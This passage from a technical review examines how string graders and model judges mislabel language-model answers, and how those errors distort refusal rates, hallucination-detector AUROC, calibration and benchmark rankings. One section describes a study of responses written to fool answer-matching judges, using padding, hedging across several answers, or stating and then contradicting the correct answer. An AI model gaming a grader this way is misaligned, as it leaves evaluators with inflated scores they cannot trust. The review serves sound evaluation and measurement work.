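The same difference appears with answers written in ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues had two model judges label each response separately for refusal and for unsafe compliance, then compared the judges' labels with human labels on a sample of 185 responses. Both judges agreed with people more closely on refusal than on unsafe compliance. The study's clearest result about refusals also changed little from one judge to the other. Changing which part of the request was in Spanish altered Mistral Small 4's refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points according to one judge and 12.1 according to the other. Zhou and colleagues recommend interpreting refusal and unsafe compliance separately. A tester who reports a rate of unsafe answers should also name the judge used.

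Errors in the refusal grader matter less when a second check examines the content. Quan and colleagues simulated their trained judge's mistakes 10,000 times and found that they changed a model's risk rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. A refusal mistaken for compliance seldom contains a protein sequence, so it usually fails the next check anyway. Marking a compliant response as a refusal is worse, because the software then never examines it. On the 200 labelled responses, the keyword list made that mistake 4 times and the trained judge 13 times. The keyword list may therefore have been the better choice for deciding which responses to pass on, even though it would have badly understated how often the models refused.

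## Correctness labels in hallucination and calibration tests

Language models sometimes make false statements, called hallucinations, that are as fluent as their true ones. One way to detect them is to look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output, such as a low probability for the generated words. A program could then warn the user or withhold the answer. To test such a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and they often use a string grader to label them. Grading mistakes can make the detector look better or worse than it is.

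### Scoring a detector in two stages

In the first stage, a model answers benchmark questions and the detector gives each answer a doubt score without using the reference answer. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities the model gave each word of its answer, and a lower product means more doubt. Another, called semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, and a wider spread of meanings means more doubt. In the second stage, a grader compares each answer with the reference and labels it true or false. The researchers then measure how well the doubt scores separate the true answers from the false ones.

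The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen false answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two true answers score 0.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.3 and 0.9. The false answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every false answer above every true one gives 1.

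A system is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence a well-calibrated system states would leave its AUROC unchanged but make it underconfident.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, helped to establish ROUGE-L as a source of correctness labels. It counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference passed a fixed threshold. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven studies that tested detectors on question answering, eight of which used ROUGE or token F1 for at least some labels. There was no standard threshold. *Revisiting Uncertainty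 Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that some studies used 0.5 and others tried values from 0.1 to 1.

### Label errors unrelated to the detector

Suppose first that the grader's errors have nothing to do with the doubt scores, either among true answers or among false ones. The errors put some true answers in the group labelled false and some false answers in the group labelled true, which makes the groups more alike. Let $x$ be the share of answers labelled true that really are true, and $y$ the share of answers labelled false that really are false. If the detector's real AUROC is $A$, the measured value is

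$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(A-0.5)(x+y-1)$$

If half the answers are true and the grader mislabels one answer in ten at random, $x$ and $y$ are both 0.9, and a real AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, $A(1-2p)+p$, where $p$ is the share of labels that are wrong. The two formulas agree when true and false answers are equally common.

Grading errors can lower the measured AUROC much more when most answers are true. At the error rates reported earlier for Bing Chat on Natural Questions, the string grader rejected so many right answers that only a little over half of the answers it labelled false were actually false. A detector with a real AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.65 against those labels.

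Errors of this kind pull every detector's score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so a large enough test should still rank the detectors correctly. Santilli and colleagues call the resulting estimate "unbiased", which is true of the ranking but not of the scores.

### Overconfidence that a grader hides

False accepts can also make an overconfident system look well calibrated. Suppose every answer is a year and the grader accepts any year with three of its four digits right. In the earlier birth-year example, about a quarter of wrong answers passed such a rule. The system below answers 100 questions at each of three levels of confidence.

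| Stated confidence | Truly right | Wrong but accepted | Marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 70% | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 55% | 40 | 15 | 55 |

The system is overconfident at every confidence level, by up to 15 points, but the grader's marks match its stated confidence exactly. The hidden overconfidence is greatest where the system is least sure, because it gives more wrong answers there for the grader to accept. AUROC falls only from 0.69 to 0.66, so it gives little sign of the problem.

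False rejects have the opposite effect, making a system look overconfident. If a grader accepts 80% of right answers and no wrong ones, a system that is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence appears to be right on only 72%. A developer who corrected this apparent overconfidence would make the system too cautious. Mistaken signs of overconfidence are probably the more common problem in open-domain question answering, where false rejects outnumber false accepts.

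### Label errors that follow length

Label errors can raise a detector's AUROC if they depend on something that also affects the detector's scores. The best-documented such factor is answer length. ROUGE-L, like token F1, lowers the score for extra words. At a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer with a one-word reference passes only if it has five words or fewer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." This answer is correct, but it scores 0.15 against the reference "1813", so the grader labels it false.

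An invented example shows how this can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a system gives 50 true answers and 50 false ones, and half of each group are long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose also that ROUGE-L accepts the 25 short true answers and rejects everything else. All the answers labelled true are then short, while two-thirds of those labelled false are long, so the same detector scores 0.83. A detector that flagged short answers would score 0.17.

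Many detectors respond to answer length without being designed to. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.9, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for a two-word answer and 0.35 for a ten-word answer. The longer answer looks more doubtful even though every word was equally probable. Some versions of semantic entropy also multiply word probabilities this way.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven graders, four models and four datasets. Two baselines measured only an answer's length, in characters or in tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). These baselines did well when word overlap or sentence embeddings supplied the labels, but came last when model judges supplied them.

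Four people also labelled each of 450 answers. The model judges agreed with them best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that requires every reference word to appear but doesn't penalise extra ones. String matching therefore does better without the length penalty and the threshold, which cause most of the errors. But that version, like substring search, would accept a list of guesses that includes the right answer.

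Researchers can also favour a detector by their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the grader and settings that gave each detector its best result on each dataset. Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model gave its own words on average, then ranked among the top three detectors on 44% of the datasets, up from 12.5% when the grade was an average of several model judges. Answer length reached the top three on 56% of the datasets, up from 31%. Its 31% under the model judges suggests that length sometimes carries real information about truth, although it ranked last in the other study.

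### Replacing ROUGE-L with a model judge

Janiak and colleagues measured how much hallucination detectors' scores changed when they used a different grader. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, leaving out the SQuAD passages. For each question, they graded one answer and sampled ten more for the detectors that need several. They labelled each graded answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once by asking GPT-4o mini whether it was correct. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

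Besides perplexity and semantic entropy, they tested length-normalised entropy, which averages improbability over sampled answers, and three detectors that use the model's internal states. EigenScore measures how much those states vary between sampled answers, and eRank and LogDet measure how spread out they are within one answer. The table gives AUROC on NQ-Open when the models saw no example questions. The detectors in its last two rows use only length, either that of the graded answer or the average over the sampled answers.

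| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |
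| Average length | 0.825 | 0.654 | 0.890 | 0.643 |

Answer length beat every real detector on both models when ROUGE-L supplied the correctness labels, but semantic entropy came first on both when the judge supplied them. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank as a hallucination detector, and it looked like the best of the six until they changed the labels. They report it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead developers of new methods.

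The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral, calculated as a percentage of the lower score. AUROC fell by 0.27, which removed about three-quarters of perplexity's margin over guessing. On TriviaQA, however, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for Llama.

The drops were larger for Mistral, probably because its answers were often long despite the instruction to be brief. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of its answers correct and the judge 39.0%, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted. Showing the models five example questions with short answers narrowed the gap. Averaged over the three datasets, perplexity on Llama then scored 0.78 under either grader, but on Mistral it still fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

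Answer length explains the results for EigenScore and eRank well, since both rose with length on both models (correlations of 0.76 to 0.89). It explains the result for perplexity on Mistral less well. Longer answers from Mistral tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), which should have lowered the detector's score under ROUGE-L. No AUROC in the paper is below 0.5, even for detectors that performed close to chance, so the researchers may have reversed the scores of any detector that would have fallen below 0.5. That would explain perplexity's high score.

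In another test, repeating sentences within Mistral's answers made the answers longer but no more or less true. With four repetitions, AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on NQ-Open.

Length still had some predictive value when the judge graded the answers, because false answers tended to be longer. When the models had seen examples, average length scored 0.713 on Mistral across the three datasets, ahead of every detector except semantic entropy, which scored 0.732. A detector that responds to length may therefore be somewhat useful, but it needs to beat a simple word count to justify the extra computation.

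Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, chosen because ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed on them. The readers found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L had labelled as hallucinations were false, compared with 74% of those the judge had labelled that way. These percentages show which grader to prefer when the two disagree, but don't estimate how often either is wrong on ordinary answers.

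### Nine hundred answers labelled by hand

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) built a larger and more representative set of human labels. They drew 300 questions at random, in about equal numbers, from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Three small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) answered each question. One person labelled all 900 answers and a second independently labelled 300; their agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

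The labels depend on what counts as a hallucination. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris". Under their rule, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is false, but adding a true detail that isn't in the reference is not a hallucination. "I am not sure" isn't one either, though Janiak and colleagues' judge would have counted it as one. How refusals are treated can affect many labels. In the earlier study, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when it had seen examples.

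People labeled 401 answers as hallucinations and 499 as acceptable. The table adds up the published error counts for ROUGE-L and for two of the seven model judges, which worked under two different instructions. Under the strict instruction, a judge labels a claim as a hallucination if the reference doesn't support it. Under the factual one, a judge does so only if the claim contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail.

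| Source of labels | Acceptable answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Kappa, by answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 63 | 195 | 0.35–0.47 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 381 | 4 | 0.02–0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 76 | 47 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 84 | 43 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual | 54 | 58 | 0.71–0.76 |

These results confirm that ROUGE-L agrees poorly with human judgments, even though Valjakka and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each answering model, using human labels on other answers. ROUGE-L seldom has this advantage in practice.

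However, the errors mostly go in the opposite direction from those in *The Illusion of Progress*. ROUGE-L missed nearly half of the hallucinations and flagged only 13% of the acceptable answers. This is probably due in large part to the threshold, which was tuned to between 0.03 and 0.07 for most of the answers. When the reference is one word, a correct answer can run to 27 words and still pass at 0.07, compared with five words at 0.3. But a threshold that low also accepts most answers that share a word or two with the reference. "Paris, founded in 1887" scores 0.4 and would pass at either threshold. So ROUGE-L doesn't always err against long correct answers, and readers can't guess which kind of error is more common unless the study reports its threshold.

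The results also qualify the advice to use a model judge. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged three-quarters of the acceptable answers, often because they included true details that the short reference left out. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 17% under the same instruction. In a separate experiment with GPT-5 mini, the definition of a hallucination mattered far more than the layout of the instructions. Switching to the factual definition in an equally short prompt raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71, and adding a detailed decision procedure raised it only to 0.74.

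A strict judge could therefore bring back the length problem. Extra details make an answer longer, so a judge that flags them favours any detector that flags long answers, much as ROUGE-L does at a high threshold. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers, the share of acceptable answers flagged under the strict instruction fell from 53% to 23%. Their study compared sources of labels, not detectors, so it doesn't show how much AUROC would change.

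### When the judge shares the detector's errors

Janiak and colleagues' revised scores are only as accurate as GPT-4o mini's labels. If the judge and a detector tend to be wrong about the same answers, the judge's labels will inflate that detector's score, just as ROUGE-L inflates the score of a detector that tracks answer length. Santilli and colleagues warn about this, particularly where the same language model is both the judge and part of the detector.

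That direct overlap seems to be absent here, because the detectors used Llama and Mistral while a different model supplied the labels. Semantic entropy is the most doubtful case, because it uses a language model to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing, and the judge makes a similar decision about the answer and the reference. If a model's sampled answers alternate between "Henry VII" and "Henry VIII" and both the detector and the judge treat the names as equivalent, semantic entropy will be low, the judge will mark the wrong name correct, and the detector will get credit for a correct prediction. Semantic entropy held up better than most detectors when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. It may be the best of them, but this kind of overlap could have helped.

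Judges also make more errors on longer answers. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, the three best judges under the factual instruction disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. These errors favour detectors that rate longer answers as more likely to be false if the judges are mostly flagging true answers, but count against those detectors if the judges are mostly missing false ones.

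Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the random variation in a detector's score. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but can't remove an error that all the judges share.

Human labels only partly answer the objection. All three sets described here support the claim that a suitable judge agrees with humans more closely than ROUGE-L does. But the researchers used these labels to check the graders, and a grader that agrees closely with humans can still produce a wrong AUROC if its remaining errors correlate with the detector's scores. Calculating each detector's AUROC from the human labels would be a more direct test.

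Such a test needs fewer labels to detect a large effect than a small one. With 200 randomly chosen answers, half of them false, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.70 is about ±0.07, and with 900 it is about ±0.035. Either sample is large enough to confirm a drop as large as perplexity's on Mistral, but even 900 labels might not show which of two detectors has the higher AUROC if they differ by only 0.02 or 0.03.

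*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for one of its four tasks and a model judge for the other three. In the human-labelled task, people had marked every passage of an answer that the supplied document didn't support. The paper tested 46 measures of doubt on three models and found that their link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. This fits with the lower scores that Janiak and colleagues obtained from their judge, but the support is indirect because the human labels recorded whether a document supported the answer, and an unsupported statement can still be true.

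Human annotators' errors are less likely than a judge's to correlate with a model's probabilities or internal states, but they can still correlate with answer length. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on answers cut off at the length limit. The difference is within the margin of error, but long answers contain more claims to check, and a tired reader can miss a false one.

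## Model judges, restricted formats and tests of the grader

Benchmark developers who don't trust string matching can have a language model compare each response with the reference answer, or ask questions whose answers can be written in only a few ways. A model judge makes different mistakes from a string grader. Restricted questions are easier to grade but often test something different.

### Judges that see the reference answer

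In 2024, only the strongest commercial models made good judges. *PEDANTS* compared automatic graders' verdicts with human ones on eight sets of questions. GPT-4 did well on all eight, while open models, which anyone can download, accepted many wrong answers.

GPT-4 was slow and expensive, so the same researchers used it to help train a much smaller grader. This grader predicts the type of question (such as who, when or where) and which of their seven quiz-based rules applies, then combines these predictions with word-overlap scores. It can therefore require an exact date but accept part of a person's name. It was also more stable than exact match across different kinds of questions.

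By mid-2025, small open models could grade about as well as much larger ones, at least when they could see the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested judges on hard mathematics problems for which a rule-based checker supplied the true marks. With the reference answer, Qwen3 1.7B reached 0.97 on Scott's pi, a measure of agreement closely related to Cohen's kappa, and DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times larger, reached 0.98. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.72 when it had to judge responses without the reference answer.

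On two sets of academic questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, recent model judges that were given the reference answer agreed with a human reader about as well as two human readers agreed with each other. When strong models judged without the reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were false accepts. These results cover only the questions that both readers thought had a single correct answer, which were less than half of the original sets.

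Several studies from 2026 checked judges on other material. *ListQA* used an open model to grade lists of facts. *Beyond Case Law* covered questions about legal statutes, *BLUEX v2* written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and *Why Don't You Know?* short factual questions.

| Study | Agreement with people | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| *ListQA* | 92.8% of 3,313 list items | slightly too strict |
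| *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% of answers | false rejects |
| *BLUEX v2* | 87.0% and 89.5% of 200 marks, with two readers | false accepts |
| *Why Don't You Know?* | 98.0% to 100%, by question type | too few errors to tell |

The score can be far off even when agreement is around 90%. The legal judge made 12 false rejects for every false accept. The published percentages imply that it accepted 85% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, which lowered a true score of 72% to 62%.

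Errors of leniency and of strictness can both disturb a ranking if they affect some models more than others, so it is unclear why *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as the better direction of error for a benchmark that ranks models. Its human check covered only 11 subquestions for each of five models, too few to show whether the judge treated the models equally. *ListQA* gives better evidence on this point, since its judge scored all three tested models slightly lower than people did, and the judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.95 or higher for each model.

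### When the reference contradicts the judge's training

A string grader always grades by the reference answer, but a model judge may not. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions with known answers and replaced each reference with a different one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then asked thirteen judges to mark two responses, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed the instructions would accept only the response matching the replacement.

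On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. The judges' worst error was rejecting responses that matched the replacement. Accuracy usually fell less when the replacement was a plausible wrong answer.

The paper's results are more encouraging about newer models than its conclusion that larger models don't solve the problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 49 points, and the version that reasons before answering lost 14. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may make the problem worse, based on how GPT-5.2 answered questions when the supplied text conflicted with the model's knowledge. That is less direct evidence than the marks a judge gives.

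Whether a judge should ignore a reference depends on which is right. On NQ-Open's faulty question about Mexico's largest ethnic group, a judge that relied on its own knowledge could correctly accept "Mestizos". But on a question about who won a recent championship, the reference may be newer than the judge's training data, and a judge that ignored it would reject correct answers.

Agreement between two judges doesn't show that the answer key is right, because both may follow a wrong key. In *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), two judges from different companies marked a system's answers to 185 expert questions and agreed on 184. The system had certified 105 of its answers as reliable, but nine of those contradicted the key. A panel of four models reviewed these nine and consistently favoured the system's answer in two cases and the key in one, leaving six unresolved. The panel could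 be wrong too, but its results suggest that the marks were less accurate than the judges' near-perfect agreement would imply.

### Responses written to win marks

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether simple tricks could raise a score. They asked two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B, about 3,600 questions and had them write an ordinary response and three altered ones:

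- a longer response with no new content
- a vague response that mentioned several possible answers if the model was unsure
- a response that began with the correct answer and later contradicted it

Four model judges then compared every response with the reference. The altered responses usually had lower average scores than the ordinary ones. The main exception was with Gemma 2 2B, a small judge that gave far higher marks than the others on GPQA Diamond and passed every response in some groups. Most of the model judges were harder to fool in this way than a substring grader, which would have accepted any response that listed the correct answer among its guesses.

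The result is less clear when judges can give partial credit. With marks between 0 and 1, the vague responses raised Qwen2.5's average GPQA mark in seven of eight comparisons, by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. They lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average mark in all eight. Khatore and colleagues recommend right-or-wrong marks, which they consider harder to manipulate.

Some of the altered responses may also have deserved lower marks. One question asks how the wavelengths emitted by a lithium ion compare with those of hydrogen. The ordinary response said they were one-ninth as long. The vague one said they were shorter and linked the factor to the square of the atomic number, but gave no figure. The vague response was also less complete, so rejecting it wouldn't show that the judge had detected a trick. People didn't mark the altered responses, so the study doesn't show how many of the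 accepted ones were wrong.

Earlier research cited by Khatore and colleagues found that length, punctuation and phrases that sound like careful reasoning can sway model judges. The findings are compatible, because a judge comparing two essays without a reference has to rely partly on how they read, while a judge with a short reference answer can check for one specific fact. Khatore and colleagues also used the same instructions for every question, whereas a system trained to score well with a particular judge could try thousands of variations and keep whatever worked. Neither they nor Chandak and colleagues tested such a system. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, since a system that does well only with the model judge might be exploiting it.

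### A blind check on LongMemEval

LongMemEval tests whether a chat assistant can recall details from old conversations. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (Knight, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) used it to study which old passages to put back into a model's prompt. The answering model first marked its own answers. When GPT-6.1 Terra regraded all 877 distinct answers, 94 marks changed, 84 of them from wrong to right.

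Two people then separately marked 125 answers without knowing why each was in the set, and discussed their disagreements. They did not see the judge's marks at either stage. Of the 100 answers chosen at random, 99 could be decided by both the judge and the two people, whose final verdicts matched the judge's on 92 (kappa 0.81). Before their discussion, the two people had agreed with each other at almost the same rate.

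The judge did much worse on another group, agreeing with the people on only 14 of 21 answers. Knight and colleagues had added these because the study's cut-offs for selecting passages depended on them. In each case, an old passage seemed to have corrected a wrong answer despite scoring low for relevance on a keyword search, an embedding comparison or both. Some of these corrections were probably grading mistakes, so errors should be more common in this group than in a random sample. A random check can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is on the answers that decide a study's conclusion.

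Five of the disagreements came from one question. In each response, the model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The judge accepted these responses and the people rejected them. Substring search would also have wrongly accepted them, although the judge may only have been applying the benchmark's marking rules literally.

### Cost and repeatability

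Using a model to judge responses now costs little compared with generating them. Chandak and colleagues calculated the cost of testing 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. With most judges, free responses plus a model judge cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they see the options. They often solve the problem first, then go through the options one by one if none matches their answer. A string grader is still cheaper, and the difference matters more when grading millions of responses, such as during training.

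Testers can also make a model judge fairly repeatable by turning off the randomness in its output and keeping a copy of an open model, since a commercial model may become unavailable when its owner retires it. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, so testers have to measure repeatability and accuracy separately. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) does this by comparing each of two locally run judges with itself and with nine human raters.

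### What restricted formats leave out

Restricting the answers a system can give also reduces grading errors. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) used several restricted formats to test whether long descriptions of a scientific profession help a model answer questions in that field. The table lists common formats and what each no longer measures.

| Format | What the grader checks | What it stops measuring |
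|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | the letter | whether the system could produce the answer unaided |
| One word or short term | the word, after clean-up | explanations, doubts and answers that need a sentence |
| Number | equality, or closeness within a margin | the method behind the number |
| Fixed identifier, such as a sample code | the code | knowledge of the right item without its code |
| Order of steps | the whole sequence | partial knowledge, since one swapped pair fails |

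Multiple choice has the most reliable grader in the table, because comparing two letters leaves almost no room for error. But a system can pick the right option without being able to answer the question. On the mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that multiple-choice marks agreed with free-response marks at only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had chosen the right option but couldn't produce the answer without seeing the options.

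Wrong options can also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary systems may not use these clues, but a high score on such a test doesn't prove they understood the questions.

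Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is a mammal?", make no sense without their options, and others become too vague to have one correct answer. Restricting the answer to a word or number keeps more of the original task but excludes questions that need a longer response. Kassis acknowledges that automatic rules of this kind can't judge the design of an experiment or the clarity of an explanation.

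### The BioMysteryBench grader

The strongest recent case for careful string rules comes from the same study. BioMysteryBench gives an AI agent a biological dataset and a difficult question about it. Kassis chose 60 problems with answers that a program could check, and wrote a rule for each based on the benchmark's marking instructions. Some rules accept any of several alternative names, while others require a particular set of sample codes or a number within a range.

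Kassis then invented 32 wrong answers to try to get past the rules. Some negated the right answer ("not" followed by the name), some gave an alternative, and others added extra codes or gave a number outside the range. The ordinary rules rejected only 16. Kassis also tried three stricter conditions, which reject answers that contain a negative word, give alternatives or exceed 15 words. Together they rejected 31 of the 32 and still accepted 16 of 17 correct answers. The ordinary rules also rejected the remaining correct answer, because the program read only the first number in it.

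The stricter conditions changed none of the scores on the agents' actual answers. Of the 420 attempts, 248 ended with an answer, and the ordinary rules had accepted 223 of those. All 223 also met the three stricter conditions. The agents probably didn't hedge because the instructions had asked for a single answer line in a specified format. A grader that is easy to fool in principle can therefore work well on systems that give short, direct answers.

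But the result doesn't show that all 223 answers were right. The stricter conditions check for denials, alternatives and long answers, so a short wrong answer that satisfies a rule would pass both versions. No human graded the answers. All the attempts used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and another model might hedge more often, especially if its developer trained it against this grader. Kassis, who wrote both the rules and the tests, also works for the organization that made the professional descriptions in the study.

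A larger set of 313 test answers exposed two programming errors. One rule was written for sample codes in a different form from the one the clean-up produced, so it rejected correct answers. Another accepted "LINE-2" when the answer was "LINE". Correcting these errors increased the difference between the two main versions of the agent from 9.4 to 10.0 percentage points.

Kassis found a similar error in a set of climate questions. Some reference answers ended in a comma, so the grader compared a system's answer of "evaporation" with "evaporation," and marked it wrong. This caused 32 false rejects on seven questions. Feeding each reference answer back to the grader wouldn't have caught the error, because "evaporation," matches itself. The tests also needed to include the answer as a system would write it, without the comma.

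### How to check a grader

Testers can check a grader before any system answers a question. For each type of question, they write correct answers in unusual forms and wrong answers that look right, then run the grader on them. Suppose the question is "Which king founded the Tudor dynasty?" and the reference answer is "Henry VII". The table compares an edit-distance grader, with a threshold of 0.8, to a substring grader that matches only whole words.

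| Test response | Correct? | Edit distance | Substring search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry VII of England | yes | rejects (0.45) | accepts |
| Henry Tudor | yes | rejects (0.55) | rejects |
| Henry VIII | no | accepts (0.90) | rejects |
| Not Henry VII | no | rejects (0.69) | accepts |
| Henry VII or Henry VIII | no | rejects (0.39) | accepts |

Each grader gets only two of the five right. These tests show which mistakes are possible but not how common they are, so the next step is to read real responses.

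For each system, testers should draw separate random samples of the responses that the grader accepted and those it rejected, so that annotators see enough of both groups even when one is small. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) set a partial precedent by giving its human annotators equal numbers of claims that a model judge had called supported and unsupported. Annotators shouldn't know the grader's verdict or which system wrote the response. At least two should mark each response independently before settling any disagreements, as in the LongMemEval check.

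Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions, and people read 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses from each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the grader | 700 | 720 |
| Wrong among 100 accepted responses | 4 | 14 |
| Rejected by the grader | 300 | 280 |
| Right among 100 rejected responses | 20 | 10 |
| Estimated right answers | 732 | 647 |
| Share of right answers accepted | 92% | 96% |
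| Share of wrong answers accepted | 10% | 29% |

For system A, 96% of the 700 accepted responses and 20% of the 300 rejected ones are right, so 672 + 60 = 732 of its 1,000 responses are right. The grader had put B two points ahead, but A is ahead by about 8.5 points, give or take 6. In the combined sample, 9% of accepted responses are wrong and 15% of rejected ones are right. Applying these pooled rates to both systems would have hidden A's lead and left B ahead.

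The samples have to be weighted by the size of each group. The grader agrees with people on 176 of the 200 responses sampled from system A, or 88%. The weighted estimate for all 1,000 responses is 91%, because accepted responses are more common and the grader makes fewer mistakes on them.

Sampling accepted and rejected attempts separately helps most when scores are low. Suppose a grader accepts 30 of 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task. A random sample of 200 attempts would include only about six of those 30. With separate samples, testers could read all 30 and a random 200 of the 970 rejected attempts. If two of those 200 were successes, the best estimate would be about ten missed successes in total, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 35. To rule that out, testers would have to read more of the rejected attempts. It also helps to read any other responses that could change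 the study's conclusion, and to report them separately from the random samples.

Testers should publish the grading program, including its clean-up steps and any threshold, along with the reference answers, the responses and the four counts for each system. For a model judge, they should also publish the exact model version and the instructions it was given. Knight and colleagues released their answers and grading records, so anyone who disagrees with the marks on the disputed question can change them and recalculate the results. Kassis kept the evaluation logs private, so outsiders can't check whether the 223 accepted answers were right.
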